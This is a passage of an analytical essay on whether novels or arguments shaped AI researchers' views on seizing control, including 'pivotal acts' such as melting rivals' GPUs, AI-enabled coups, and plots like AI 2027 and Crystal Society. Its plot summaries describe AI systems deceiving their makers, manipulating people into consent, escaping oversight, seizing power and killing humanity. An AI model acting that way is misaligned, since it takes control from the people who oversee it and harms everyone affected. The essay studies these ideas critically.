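Several people replied that Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. They said supporters of pivotal acts know that regulation would be better but don't expect anyone to persuade the United Nations. As one commenter put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another disputed a premise that Critch had accepted, arguing that a leading project with a safe AI could perhaps protect people by developing vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals strike deals, without shutting anyone down. On that view, the argument for pivotal acts fails regardless of who should carry them out.

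In June, Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), suggested that many companies and states could together build an "AI immune system", so that no single actor would have to change the world alone. The system would consist of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that disable rogue computers with electromagnetic pulses. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how the world dictatorship running these devices would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. Another commenter suggested that the pulse devices might in practice be missiles, and wondered what would happen when the rogue AI seemed to be in Russia or China.

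Critch seems right that a company that plans to disable its competitors gives them a reason to hurry, even if it never succeeds.

Yudkowsky is right that a plan with many participants can hide as much coercion as a plan with one. He and Critch disagree mostly about whether governments will act in time. By October 2026 the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026). This slightly supports Critch, though the system may be far too weak to stop developers.

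The exchange also gives some support to the view that people got their beliefs from argument, because both sides give reasons and hardly anyone mentions a novel. But the people Critch met could have recited a three-step argument for a belief they first picked up somewhere else.

### The rule against learning from stories

The community's explicit rule against treating fiction as evidence is older than HPMOR. In their wiki entry *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He set out the reasoning in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), after years of mentioning advanced AI to people and hearing about *The Terminator* in reply.

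Yudkowsky mainly objects that a story can't express uncertainty. He gives the example of a space hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A novelist has to pick one, and the reader then starts from that pick. Narrowing 1,024 equally likely futures down to one takes ten bits of evidence, since each bit halves the number left. Somebody who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all of that work, and answering the question carefully won't make up for it.

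He doesn't think viewers believe the films. He thinks they treat the films more like history from another planet, and ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as they might ask about a war in fourteenth-century Italy.

Bostrom had described a related problem, "good-story bias", in *Existential Risks*. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good plot. Few films show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom recommends putting more weight on boring possibilities and less on dramatic ones.

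Someone who followed Bostrom's advice to give less credence to scenarios that make good stories would take Yudkowsky's warning a bit more seriously and his solution, a pivotal act, a bit less. Everyone dropping dead in the same second would make a poor plot, so the advice favours Yudkowsky's disaster over a war with robots. A small team saving the world with one bold act would make an excellent plot and years of negotiation over chip inspections would make a terrible one, so the advice favours negotiation over a pivotal act.

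The community has sometimes applied the rule to beliefs about power. In *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* (2013), a forum member pointed out that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is no evidence that a dictatorship could last forever. Orwell had also wrongly predicted that British democracy would not survive the war.

Yudkowsky's own essay shows that knowing about a bias doesn't reliably remove it. During a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much cleverer, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a Vernor Vinge character who has advanced implants but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and then wondered what he was saying, since he had been warning people about this mistake for years. He caught himself, but this was an easy case because the character had a name. A reader who assumes that governments are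 always slow may not remember that the assumption came from a novel.

Experiments on other biases point the same way. In 1996 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned some participants that an irrelevant number might sway their estimates, and it swayed them anyway. The experiment used numbers rather than fiction, so it is only suggestive. Three years before he began a very long novel, Yudkowsky himself seemed to doubt that people can correct for films afterwards, and asked why "invite the vampire into your house" at all.

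The rule discourages people from citing stories, so the fact that essays about pivotal acts rarely mention novels is weak evidence that novels didn't influence them.

### Rivals, coups and wars

People also form beliefs about power by watching others try to get it. The OpenAI emails are an example. When Altman first proposed an AI project to Musk in May 2015, he wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". This is close to Yudkowsky's premise that nobody can simply decline to build AI, but Altman proposed to build it first and let the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit.

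When Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk in 2017 about an "AGI dictatorship", they argued from his behaviour. He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had shown them during the negotiations that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They could have reached that view without reading any fiction. But they may still have needed some earlier idea of what AGI could do to see a risk of dictatorship in a quarrel about shares and board seats.

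*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, draws on political history. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and either group can refuse. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection. The report warns about a few people having sole access to the most powerful AI, as well as about the personally obedient and secretly loyal systems that Hadshar also describes in her profile. It calls for safeguards against anyone taking control, including the companies that build the AI.

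No coup has yet used an army of machines, so arguing from history means extending a well-documented pattern to a case that nobody has seen. But the pattern comes from actual coups, which are better evidence than a novel.

History can also lead people to want a decisive advantage. In the section of *Situational Awareness* titled "The Free World Must Prevail", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military lead, and that democracies had better get it before China does. He opens with Winston Churchill's words on the permanence of war and the possibility of a bomb "no bigger than an orange" that could destroy a block of buildings. Past struggles for power therefore led one group of writers to conclude that nobody should get too far ahead, and Aschenbrenner to conclude that his own side must. Neither conclusion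 depended on fiction, and what somebody has read, whether history or fiction, may not be a good predictor of which one they will draw.

### How "melt the GPUs" reached OpenAI

In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. The Information first reported this, and Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* gives a full account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The reporting relies on two people who knew what Altman had said, so the details are less certain than those of a published essay.

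Altman's preferred proposal was an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The next was the "Demis plan", named after an idea Hassabis had proposed about ten years earlier, in which the main labs would merge or pool their results in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The last was the "Eliezer plan", in which the first developer whose AI can improve itself would use the resulting economic power to deprive everyone else of computing power and "melt everyone else's GPUs".

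The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He had included it for completeness. Long reports that some employees took this as a criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its central figures. Altman also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. In April he had likened the pull of controlling AGI to Tolkien's "ring of power". He may sincerely dislike the plan, but his remark is weak evidence of that, because a chief executive would be unlikely to tell his staff that he liked it.

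Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026) notes that extreme schemes once discussed mostly among AI safety researchers were now on a company's agenda. Yudkowsky discussed melting GPUs with Ngo in 2021 and used the example again in his 2022 list, people repeated versions of it at events, and four years later Altman mentioned it at work. No novel appears in this sequence, which supports the view that the idea spread through essays and conversation. The case also shows that a person can know the idea well and reject it.

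The version that reached OpenAI, though, kept the picture of melting chips but not really Yudkowsky's argument. It replaced the tiny machines with economic power and left out his statement that he didn't advocate the plan, which now had his name on it. Since 2023 he has publicly called for governments to restrict and track the chips used to train AI, which is closer to the proposal Altman liked.

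That picture is a very short piece of science fiction, with an invented technology, a daring plan and a world that is safe afterwards. People remembered it better than the premises around it, which is roughly what Harms would predict about stories. People who credit argument therefore have to concede that the essays contain small fictions, which may be part of what persuades readers. They can keep their main point, because Yudkowsky told his readers that the scene was an example and invited them to attack the premises, which novelists rarely do. But in any comparison of essay readers with novel readers, the essay readers would also have read some fiction, only less of it.

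### How readers and non-readers can differ when reading changed nobody

Even if surveys showed that researchers who had read HPMOR were much more likely than others to approve of pivotal acts, the novel might have had no effect. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 200 researchers, 100 bold by temperament and 100 cautious. Bold people like novels about bold people, so 80 of the bold researchers have read the book, but only 20 of the cautious ones have. Suppose also that half of the bold researchers and a tenth of the cautious ones approve of pivotal acts, whether or not they have read the book.

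| Temperament | Readers | Readers who approve | Non-readers | Non-readers who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Cautious | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

Among readers, 42% approve, compared with 18% of non-readers. The book caused none of this 24-point gap, which exists because most of the readers were bold before they read it. Half of the bold researchers approve, whether or not they read the book. Approval among cautious researchers is also the same for readers and non-readers.

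Libertarianism is another possible cause, besides boldness. A commenter on Critch's first post suspected that some of the opposition to regulation came from the libertarian background of some of the field's founders. Libertarians who distrust governments might well enjoy novels in which governments are useless and prefer a plan that doesn't depend on governments. Beliefs can also influence fiction. Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligent AI for years before he started HPMOR, so if the novel and his strategy resemble each other, he may have put his existing views into both.

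Selection can also hide a real influence. Suppose most HPMOR readers picked it up for the jokes and the magic, and only 10% of its readers would have approved of pivotal acts without it. The novel raises this to 20%. People who skipped it came to the field through *Superintelligence*, and 30% of them approve. A survey would show that the novel's readers were less likely to approve than everyone else, even though the novel had doubled their approval rate.

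A researcher could try to correct for this by measuring people's temperament and comparing those with similar temperaments, as in the table. That works only if temperament comes before the reading. If reading *Dune* at 12 made someone bold, they would already count as bold before reading HPMOR at 25, and the comparison would miss *Dune*'s effect.

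## The view that the stories warn against taking control, and what their plots show

People who think fiction shaped AI researchers' beliefs about power and people who think arguments did can agree that the stories make taking control look attractive. Some of the most powerful people in AI have drawn the opposite lesson, at least in public, and cite fiction as a reason to distrust anyone who wants to control the technology. Anyone can check this interpretation against the plots, which is easier than finding out whether the stories influenced anybody.

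### The ring of power

The best-known example is a blog post Altman wrote on 10 April 2026, hours after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He was trying to explain why the AI companies had fought each other so bitterly. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring, he added, was the "totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one who controls AGI, not AGI itself. According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, his remedy was "for no one to have the ring", which he hoped to achieve by empowering individuals and keeping democratic institutions in charge.

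In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the dark lord Sauron made and then lost a ring that lets him dominate others. It comes to Frodo, a hobbit with no political ambitions. Frodo offers it to the wizard Gandalf and later to the elf queen Galadriel, and both refuse because they expect they would begin by doing good and end as tyrants. Boromir, a soldier whose country is losing the war against Sauron, wants to use the Ring against him. He tries to take it from Frodo by force and regrets it almost at once. Frodo carries the Ring to the volcano where he can destroy it, but then claims it for himself. The Ring is destroyed only because Gollum, a wretched former owner, bites it off Frodo's finger and falls into the fire with it.

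Few novels go as far as *The Lord of the Rings* in denying that the right person could make good use of power like the Ring's. Tolkien still has Boromir argue, reasonably, that it would be foolish to throw away a weapon the enemy will certainly use if he finds it. Altman made a similar case to Musk in 2015 for building AI before Google did, though he at least proposed that the technology should belong to the world.

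Tolkien's characters also can't share the Ring, because only one person at a time can wield it, so they have to destroy it. PC Gamer mocked Altman's remedy as "an AGI hula hoop". His distinction between AGI and the wish to control it partly answers the joke, since people could give up the wish and keep the technology. It is less clear whether OpenAI has given up that wish. Altman wrote that the company wanted a voice but not all the power. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* replied that his appeal to the democratic process had meant, in Illinois, "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability".

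Altman had faced the same comparison a year earlier, at the TED conference in April 2025. Chris Anderson, who runs TED, showed a picture of the ring on stage and raised Musk's claim that it had corrupted Altman. Anderson thought the charge might apply to Musk too. When Altman asked for examples, Anderson mentioned OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit. Altman answered that people change gradually and that he didn't feel any different. Someone corrupted by power would presumably say the same, so we can learn very little from his answer.

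These exchanges suggest that people recognize the pursuit of power more easily in others than in themselves, which makes the warning less reassuring than it sounds. A founder might slow down if he concludes that nobody should have the ring, but he has a reason to hurry if he concludes only that his rival shouldn't have it. In the same post, TheWrap reports, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", but he was referring to a critical magazine profile, not to novels.

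People who cite the plot as a warning tend to leave out that it also contains more or less a pivotal act. A small group of friends sets out in secret to do one thing, in one place, that will end the danger for everybody. A council with members from several peoples approves the plan, but nobody consults the populations of Middle-earth. When the plan works, Sauron's power collapses within minutes and a good king takes the throne of Boromir's country. Frodo's mission differs from melting all the GPUs in one important way, because it removes a power from the world without leaving it in anybody's hands. A company that melted everyone else's chips would presumably still have its own AI.

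### Amodei and the Culture

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, drew a more hopeful lesson from *The Player of Games*, a 1988 novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. He discusses it near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how well things might go with powerful AI. The novel belongs to a series about the Culture, a rich galactic society run by superintelligent machines called Minds. In the novel, a famous game player named Gurgeh travels to a brutal empire that chooses its emperor through an enormously complicated game, and he beats the emperor at it.

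Amodei thinks this shows that fairness and cooperation can win even where ruthlessness should have the advantage. He writes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" because they are "the sum of a million small decisions" that draw people onto the same side. On this reading, good values spread because people keep choosing them, so nobody has to seize power. daHIFI (2024) posted Amodei's passage to the discussion site MetaFilter in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*.

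The philosopher Joseph Heath starts *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) from a similar thought. A friend who was recommending Banks explained the Culture to him by comparing it to the street dogs of Thailand. She said that if dogs of any breed are released there, their descendants look like all the other street dogs within a couple of generations. The comparison makes the Culture sound like something that other societies turn into if left alone.

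In *The Player of Games*, however, the Culture sets out to bring the empire down. Special Circumstances, the branch that runs its secret operations, plans Gurgeh's journey there for that purpose and doesn't tell him. A machine blackmails him into going after he cheats in a match at home. The empire does fall. Its rulers watch torture for entertainment, so its fall is hard to regret, but nobody has asked its subjects what they want. A reader could learn from the book that good values win by attraction, or that a much stronger civilisation can secretly overthrow a weaker one and be right to do it.

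Amodei's own plan has elements of both. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood reproduces in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests that a coalition of democracies should try to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries, and then use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

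This would be a public policy of elected governments, which is very different from a plot by Special Circumstances, but it is still a plan to use a lead in AI to decide what the world order will be. There's no good reason to think Banks gave Amodei the idea. The precedent Amodei mentions is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

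Life in the Culture is wonderful, and the humans aren't in charge. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* notes that the Culture has no laws, nothing that most people would call a government, and Minds that hold all the power. Citizens can leave, and they vote on some large questions, but they could hardly overrule the Minds. Banks told an interviewer in 2008 that the Culture was his "secular heaven" and that he would love to live there.

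Banks gave the Culture's enemies good arguments. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights the Culture because he doesn't want machines to run everything. *Look to Windward* follows a soldier from a society where the Culture's well-meant meddling set off a civil war that killed billions. Anyone who reads several of the novels will find both the case for benevolent interference and some of its terrible results.

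The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) argue in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that this ambivalence is part of what makes Banks useful to the leaders of AI companies. Special Circumstances does "evil to cause good", so people who are sure of their own good intentions can see themselves as a justified exception to the rules. Banks's admirers include powerful people. Hassabis has called the Culture series "formative" and the best picture of a future after AGI. Musk named his family office after *Excession*, another Culture novel, and has described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described.

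Boucher and McAvan think the novels gave these men a ready-made vision and a way to justify it, but they don't claim that the novels determined what any of them did. Even the weaker claim is hard to establish, because liking the Culture doesn't show which part of it someone likes. A reader might be drawn to the secret agents who break the rules, the funny names of the spaceships, or the abundance.

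One commenter on MetaFilter objected instead that Amodei had really asked what would happen "if we had AGI and fully automated luxury space communism", and had left out who would pay for it and why. The objection matters for power as well as money. The Culture has no companies and nobody owns the Minds, so a reader who applies the novel to Anthropic has to take into account that the company owns its models.

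By January 2026 Amodei was using fiction to warn people. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens one question, it would be how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The essay lists five dangers from powerful AI, including that a dictator or a rogue company might use it to dominate the world. Its first numbered section, on AI that acts against its makers' wishes, takes its title from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Amodei also complains that some of the people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 sounded like science fiction. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi pointed out that this was an odd complaint from someone who had just opened with a science fiction film.

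In that section he worries that AI models might learn to rebel from the many stories about rebellious AIs in their training data. It would be slightly surprising if novels could give a language model ideas about power but had no such effect on the people who build it. The cases differ, though, because a model learns nearly everything from text, while people also learn from being around other people.

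### Two ways to read HPMOR

Near the end of HPMOR, Harry is at Voldemort's mercy in a graveyard, naked and surrounded by Voldemort's armed followers. Voldemort has overlooked the fact that Harry is still holding his wand, but when he asks his followers whether he has missed anything, none of them dares to speak.

A LessWrong member used this scene to criticise the AI safety community, while stressing that Yudkowsky was not Voldemort. The member thought the community had become a group of very similar people around Berkeley who deferred to a few leaders. When MIRI discussed moving its headquarters, people wrote a lot about ticks and mosquitoes and almost nothing about who they would never meet in the new place. The member wanted the community to ally with conservatives and classical liberals, who already dislike unaccountable rulers and might readily oppose an AI "sovereign".

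Although the proposal about allies is a warning about power, the scene itself is mainly about the danger of yes-men. If one of the Death Eaters had spoken up, Voldemort would have taken the wand and won, so a reader could learn the scene's lesson and use it to plan a better takeover.

The rest of the plot is just as open to interpretation. Harry, a scientist's adopted son, arrives at a school for wizards at eleven and tries to work out what rules magic follows. He has large ambitions, which he prefers to call "world optimisation" rather than "world domination". His most brilliant teacher, Professor Quirrell, tells the school that magical Britain should unite behind a strong leader. Harry disagrees in public, but he trusts Quirrell enough to help him break a notorious murderer out of prison, after coming to believe she was a victim herself.

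Later the wizards' parliament votes to send Harry's friend Hermione, who is twelve, to the same prison for a crime she didn't commit, and Harry has to buy her freedom. A troll then kills her. Quirrell turns out to be Voldemort, and gets hold of the Philosopher's Stone, which can make magical changes permanent. He brings Hermione back to life for his own sake. He plans to live forever, prophecies suggest that Harry will destroy the world, and he wants her to hold Harry back.

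As a further precaution, he makes Harry swear an Unbreakable Vow before trying to kill him. The vow, a magical promise that can't be broken, requires Harry to take no chances with the world's survival. If Harry ever thinks that keeping the vow would itself end the world, he must honestly confide in a friend and get their agreement before acting on that belief.

Harry then uses magic to make threads too thin to see, loops them around the necks of the Death Eaters and pulls them tight. About three dozen die at once, including his friend Draco's father. He knocks Voldemort out, wipes his memory and turns him into the gem of a ring. He arranges the evidence so that Hermione gets the credit. Dumbledore, the old headmaster, is trapped outside time but has left instructions that give Harry much of his authority. Harry also keeps the Stone, which he hopes to use to end death.

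A careful reader could see all this as an argument for taking control. The parliament is cruel and stupid, so appealing to it is pointless. Harry saves everyone through one secret, violent act, which he thinks up in a few minutes and carries out with a technology nobody else understands. He lies to the public about it and ends the book with more power than he had at the beginning, and the results look good. A reader who knows Yudkowsky's GPU example might also notice that it and Harry's act both involve using something tiny and unstoppable to disable every opponent at once.

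Another careful reader could see the book as a warning against taking control. Voldemort is the cleverest person in it and the one who has thought hardest about why he should rule. Harry's confidence repeatedly leads him into disaster, and his worst mistake is to trust a brilliant man who shares his contempt for ordinary people. According to prophecy, Harry himself might end the world. He becomes safe to have around only after someone binds him with a promise he can't cleverly evade and gives him a friend with better judgement.

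The vow seems to favour neither reader completely. It counts against the first because a book in favour of letting gifted people do as they like would hardly end by binding the most gifted of them. But it counts against the second because Harry swears only not to destroy the world. He doesn't swear to share power, obey a government or give back the Stone, and the only person whose agreement he ever needs is a friend. A reader who learned about power from the vow would probably come away more worried about a careless hero than an unelected one, and some people feel the same way about pivotal acts.

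### What Yudkowsky says he intended

The preface to HPMOR warns readers that not everything Harry does "is a lesson in wisdom" and that advice from the darker characters may be "dangerously double-edged". Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, reproduces the text under *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Some fans weren't convinced by this warning, and one compared the book to Ayn Rand's novels because characters who share the author's worldview win out over those who don't.

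In 2025, Yudkowsky discussed the book further with a fellow writer, Gretta, in *HPMOR*. He told her that Harry is Yudkowsky at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off" and the numbers for wisdom and toughness swapped, as if on a role-playing game's character sheet. Harry's flaw is that he charges ahead. Yudkowsky had done the same when he was young, and he made the flaw sympathetic by remembering his own mistakes that had seemed reasonable at the time. This supports reading the story as a warning, although Yudkowsky also says that his younger self got some things right that other people got wrong.

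Yudkowsky's account of the adults is more awkward for readers who want to learn about institutions from the book. A familiar problem in stories about children is that a sensible child would ask an adult for help, which would end the story. Yudkowsky solved this by giving Harry reasons to distrust every adult he might have told. He recalled asking himself, "How the hell am I gonna prevent these people from being sensible?" In the book, Harry sees Dumbledore set fire to a chicken, and Professor McGonagall forbids him to come to her with suspicions about Quirrell.

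The authorities at Hogwarts are therefore useless partly because the plot would not work otherwise. For the same reason, the police in many thrillers arrive too late.

Yudkowsky also made many characters feel that they were the only sane person at Hogwarts. He mentions Harry, Quirrell, Dumbledore, Hermione, McGonagall and several others, and says they feel this "with considerable justification". A reader might grow suspicious of a conviction that so many characters share. But most readers spend far more time in Harry's head than in anyone else's, and might recognise the feeling instead.

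Yudkowsky learned from the book that readers often miss what a writer thinks is obvious. He had expected nearly everyone to realise that Quirrell was Voldemort, as the equivalent teacher was in J. K. Rowling's first Harry Potter novel, but many didn't. Some worked out a detailed case that Quirrell was Harry, travelling back in time. Yudkowsky had never thought of this, but he agrees that the clues supported it. If attentive readers could miss who the villain was, they could also miss what the author thought of the hero's ambitions. His intentions are therefore good evidence of how he saw the book, but poor evidence of how it affected anyone else.

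### Machines that take control

A machine takes over in several of the community's other favourite stories. *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by Iceman, is fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs a games company, builds an AI to run an online game and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". She goes ahead because she fears somebody else will soon build something worse.

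The AI, Princess Celestia, offers to copy people's minds into the game, where they will live happily as ponies. She can't do this without their agreement, so she manipulates them until they agree. She eventually takes the Earth apart for materials, then does the same to other planets, including some whose inhabitants don't fit her definition of human. The people she has copied are delighted with their lives as ponies, and readers disagree about whether this is a horror story.

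In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he put online in 2002, a computer takes control without even pretending to ask people first. A programmer called Lawrence builds it so that it must not allow humans to come to harm. It discovers how to rewrite physical reality, starts by saving a dying patient and ends up making death impossible for everyone. Many people find this life unbearable, even though they can have anything they want.

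Centuries later a woman called Caroline confronts Lawrence, and the argument makes the machine's reasoning collapse. The old world comes back, but she and Lawrence are the only people in it. Williams gives Caroline a strong case against comfortable captivity. But she doesn't consult anybody either, and the billions who vanish may have been content. Anyone who reads the novel as a warning against taking control has to admit that the person who ends the machine's rule also decides for the whole human race.

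Harms's *Crystal Society* (2016) is smaller in scale. Its narrator is one of several minds that share a robot's body. Each wants something different, and the narrator wants humans to know and admire it. To get free, they work together to deceive the scientists who built them. The people who distrust the robot are right, but readers see everything from the robot's side and may find themselves hoping it escapes. *Red Heart* (2025) is about a secret Chinese project whose AI, Yunna, is meant to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI that reliably obeys would solve the problem in *Crystal Society* but raise the question of whose orders it should follow. Harms says he let the Chinese communists argue their own side of that question.

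These stories are all warnings, but most warn about badly chosen goals or machines that nobody can control, rather than about taking control. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act begins with the danger that somebody will build a machine like that. A reader alarmed by *Friendship is Optimal* might decide that nobody should build Celestia, or might think along the same lines as Hanna and decide that someone more careful than her should build an AI first and stop everyone else.

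### Companies and committees that take control

The opening chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a takeover that goes smoothly. A secret team inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it locked away. Prometheus earns money by doing small online jobs, then makes films, then designs products that the Omegas sell through front companies. The Omegas buy news channels, win people's trust with good journalism, and later use the channels to promote political movements that weaken every existing government. In the end a single power runs the planet for the first time, and most people do not know who is behind it.

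The Omegas are idealists, and they hurry because they expect someone less idealistic to take control if they don't. Life improves for nearly everyone. No character makes a serious case against the Omegas, partly because nobody outside the team knows what is happening. The opening chapter reads as a success story, but it ends before the reader learns what they will do with the world, and Tegmark uses the rest of the book to discuss which futures people should want.

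*AI 2027*, whose readers include American officials, has two endings, and both depend on a decision by a small committee. A company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is working against it, while China is close behind. In the "race" ending, the committee of executives and officials decides to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The new AI wins the trust of the government and the army, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

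In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside experts, shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs whose reasoning people can follow. The American government transfers computing power from OpenBrain's domestic rivals to OpenBrain. The AIs negotiate a settlement with China, poverty disappears and people start to settle space. The committee still controls the most powerful technology in history, though almost nobody voted to give its members that control. Kokotajlo and his co-writers said they did not endorse many of the choices in this ending, but it is the one in which humanity survives, so it would be understandable if readers preferred it.

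The scenario therefore contains warnings against both racing and concentrated power, but the warning against racing is much more vivid, because everyone dies if the committee races. If it slows down, a few people have an alarming amount of power but happen to behave tolerably well.

### The plots side by side

The table gives answers to the same five questions about each work. Some entries, particularly in the last column, are matters of judgement.

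| Work | Who takes control? | By what means? | Do people consent? | How does it turn out? | Does an opponent get a good argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron tries to; Boromir and Frodo are tempted | A ring that dominates others | No | The Ring burns and a good king returns | Yes: Boromir, for using the Ring |
| HPMOR | Voldemort tries to; Harry ends with great power | Secret magic and sudden violence | No | Well so far, with Harry under a vow | Yes: Quirrell, for a strong leader |
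| The Culture novels | The Minds at home; Special Circumstances abroad | Superior intelligence and covert action | Partly at home; rarely abroad | Mostly well, with some disasters | Yes, in several books |
| *Friendship is Optimal* | An AI | Persuasion and mind copying | Formally, after manipulation | Happy ponies; no Earth | A little |
| *Prime Intellect* | An AI | Rewriting physical reality | No | Safe but miserable, then a collapse | Yes: Caroline |
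| *Life 3.0*, opening | A secret company team | Money, media and politics | They vote without knowing the facts | Well so far | No |
| *Crystal Society* | An AI seeks its freedom | Deceit | No | It gets away from its makers | Yes: people who distrust it |
| *Red Heart* | A secret Chinese project seeks a lead | An AI meant to accept correction | No | People struggle over who should command it | Yes: the communists |
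| *AI 2027*, race | An AI | Trust, then biological weapons | No | Nearly everyone dies | Yes: those who want to slow down |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A small committee | Obedient AI and pooled computing power | Hardly | Peace and plenty | Yes: those who fear China |

The claim that the stories warn against taking control fits *The Lord of the Rings* best, and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* fairly well. It doesn't fit the opening of *Life 3.0*, and it fits the Culture novels only if the reader focuses on the disasters. The claim that the stories glorify taking control fits no better, because most of the writers gave a reasonable argument to someone on the other side.

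The column on consent varies the least. Whether the story ends well or badly, hardly anyone asks the public before changing its future, and when people do get a say, somebody has usually manipulated them or kept the facts from them. The stories contain many arguments about which person or machine should be in charge but very few scenes in which a legislature or a treaty solves the problem, probably because legislatures are dull to read about. If readers have learned anything in common about power from these stories, it may be to expect that a few people will decide, rather than to approve of it.

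Hanna, the Omegas, Boromir and the *AI 2027* committee all have the same reason for going ahead, which is that they think somebody worse will do it otherwise. Acting on this reason ruins Boromir, and everyone dies when the committee acts on it. It works out well for the Omegas, and whether it does for Hanna depends on whether the reader thinks a world of ponies is a good outcome. Taken together, the plots don't settle whether this is a good argument for taking control.

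This comparison does not measure the stories' effect on readers, and its results depend on which stories are included. Adding a dozen novels about rebels would make resistance to power much more common in the table. The table also gives equal space to the short prelude about the Omegas and to HPMOR, a 660,000-word novel that takes far longer to read.

Readers also may not take away the lesson a plot supports. Frank Herbert said he wrote *Dune* partly as a warning about charismatic leaders, and in the sequel his hero's followers kill tens of billions of people. The society in *Dune* has banned thinking machines, but Harms grew up on the book and became a transhumanist. In *Ender's Game*, the adults in charge of Ender's training trick him into wiping out an entire species by telling him the battle is only an exercise. He spends the rest of his life trying to atone for it, but Hassabis remembered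 the book's space station.

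## Who read the stories and what they say they took from them

Readers take different things from the same novel, so it makes sense to ask them about it. Sarah Dillon, a literature professor at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure, and published the results as *What AI researchers read*. Dillon explains in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022) that engineers very rarely build something a novelist invented, and that supposed examples are often apocryphal, although people who think fiction influences science usually point to them. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a radio magazine, not in a story. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months trying to design a space elevator like the one in Clarke's fiction, but he failed.

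In the interviews, literature played a part in six areas: what researchers study, why they chose the career, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics and how they imagine future societies. Some of the effects were small. One researcher's team was already working on network technology when William Gibson's *Neuromancer* came out, and the novel mainly made them want a cooler interface. Another thought reading Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Asimov's robot stories had a larger effect on a third, who wanted to become a real-life Susan Calvin, Asimov's expert on robot minds. At one British AI centre, two communal areas are named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher took this as a hint that she ought to read them.

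The interviewees would most likely have expressed views about power when discussing future societies, where they mentioned Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, in which settlers rebel against Earth's corporations. But neither the paper's abstract nor Dillon's summary mentions power or control. The interviewees may have talked about who runs the Culture, or only about the appeal of living there without having to work.

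The study was a pilot, which can show that a kind of influence exists but not how common it is. If a tenth of all AI researchers had taken a view about power from a novel, a random sample of twenty would still miss all of them 12% of the time. The people Dillon describes work on subjects like robotics and networks, not on preventing catastrophe. They were recalling their own influences, sometimes from childhood, and nobody interviewed people who loved Asimov but went into unrelated careers.

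### HPMOR's readers on LessWrong

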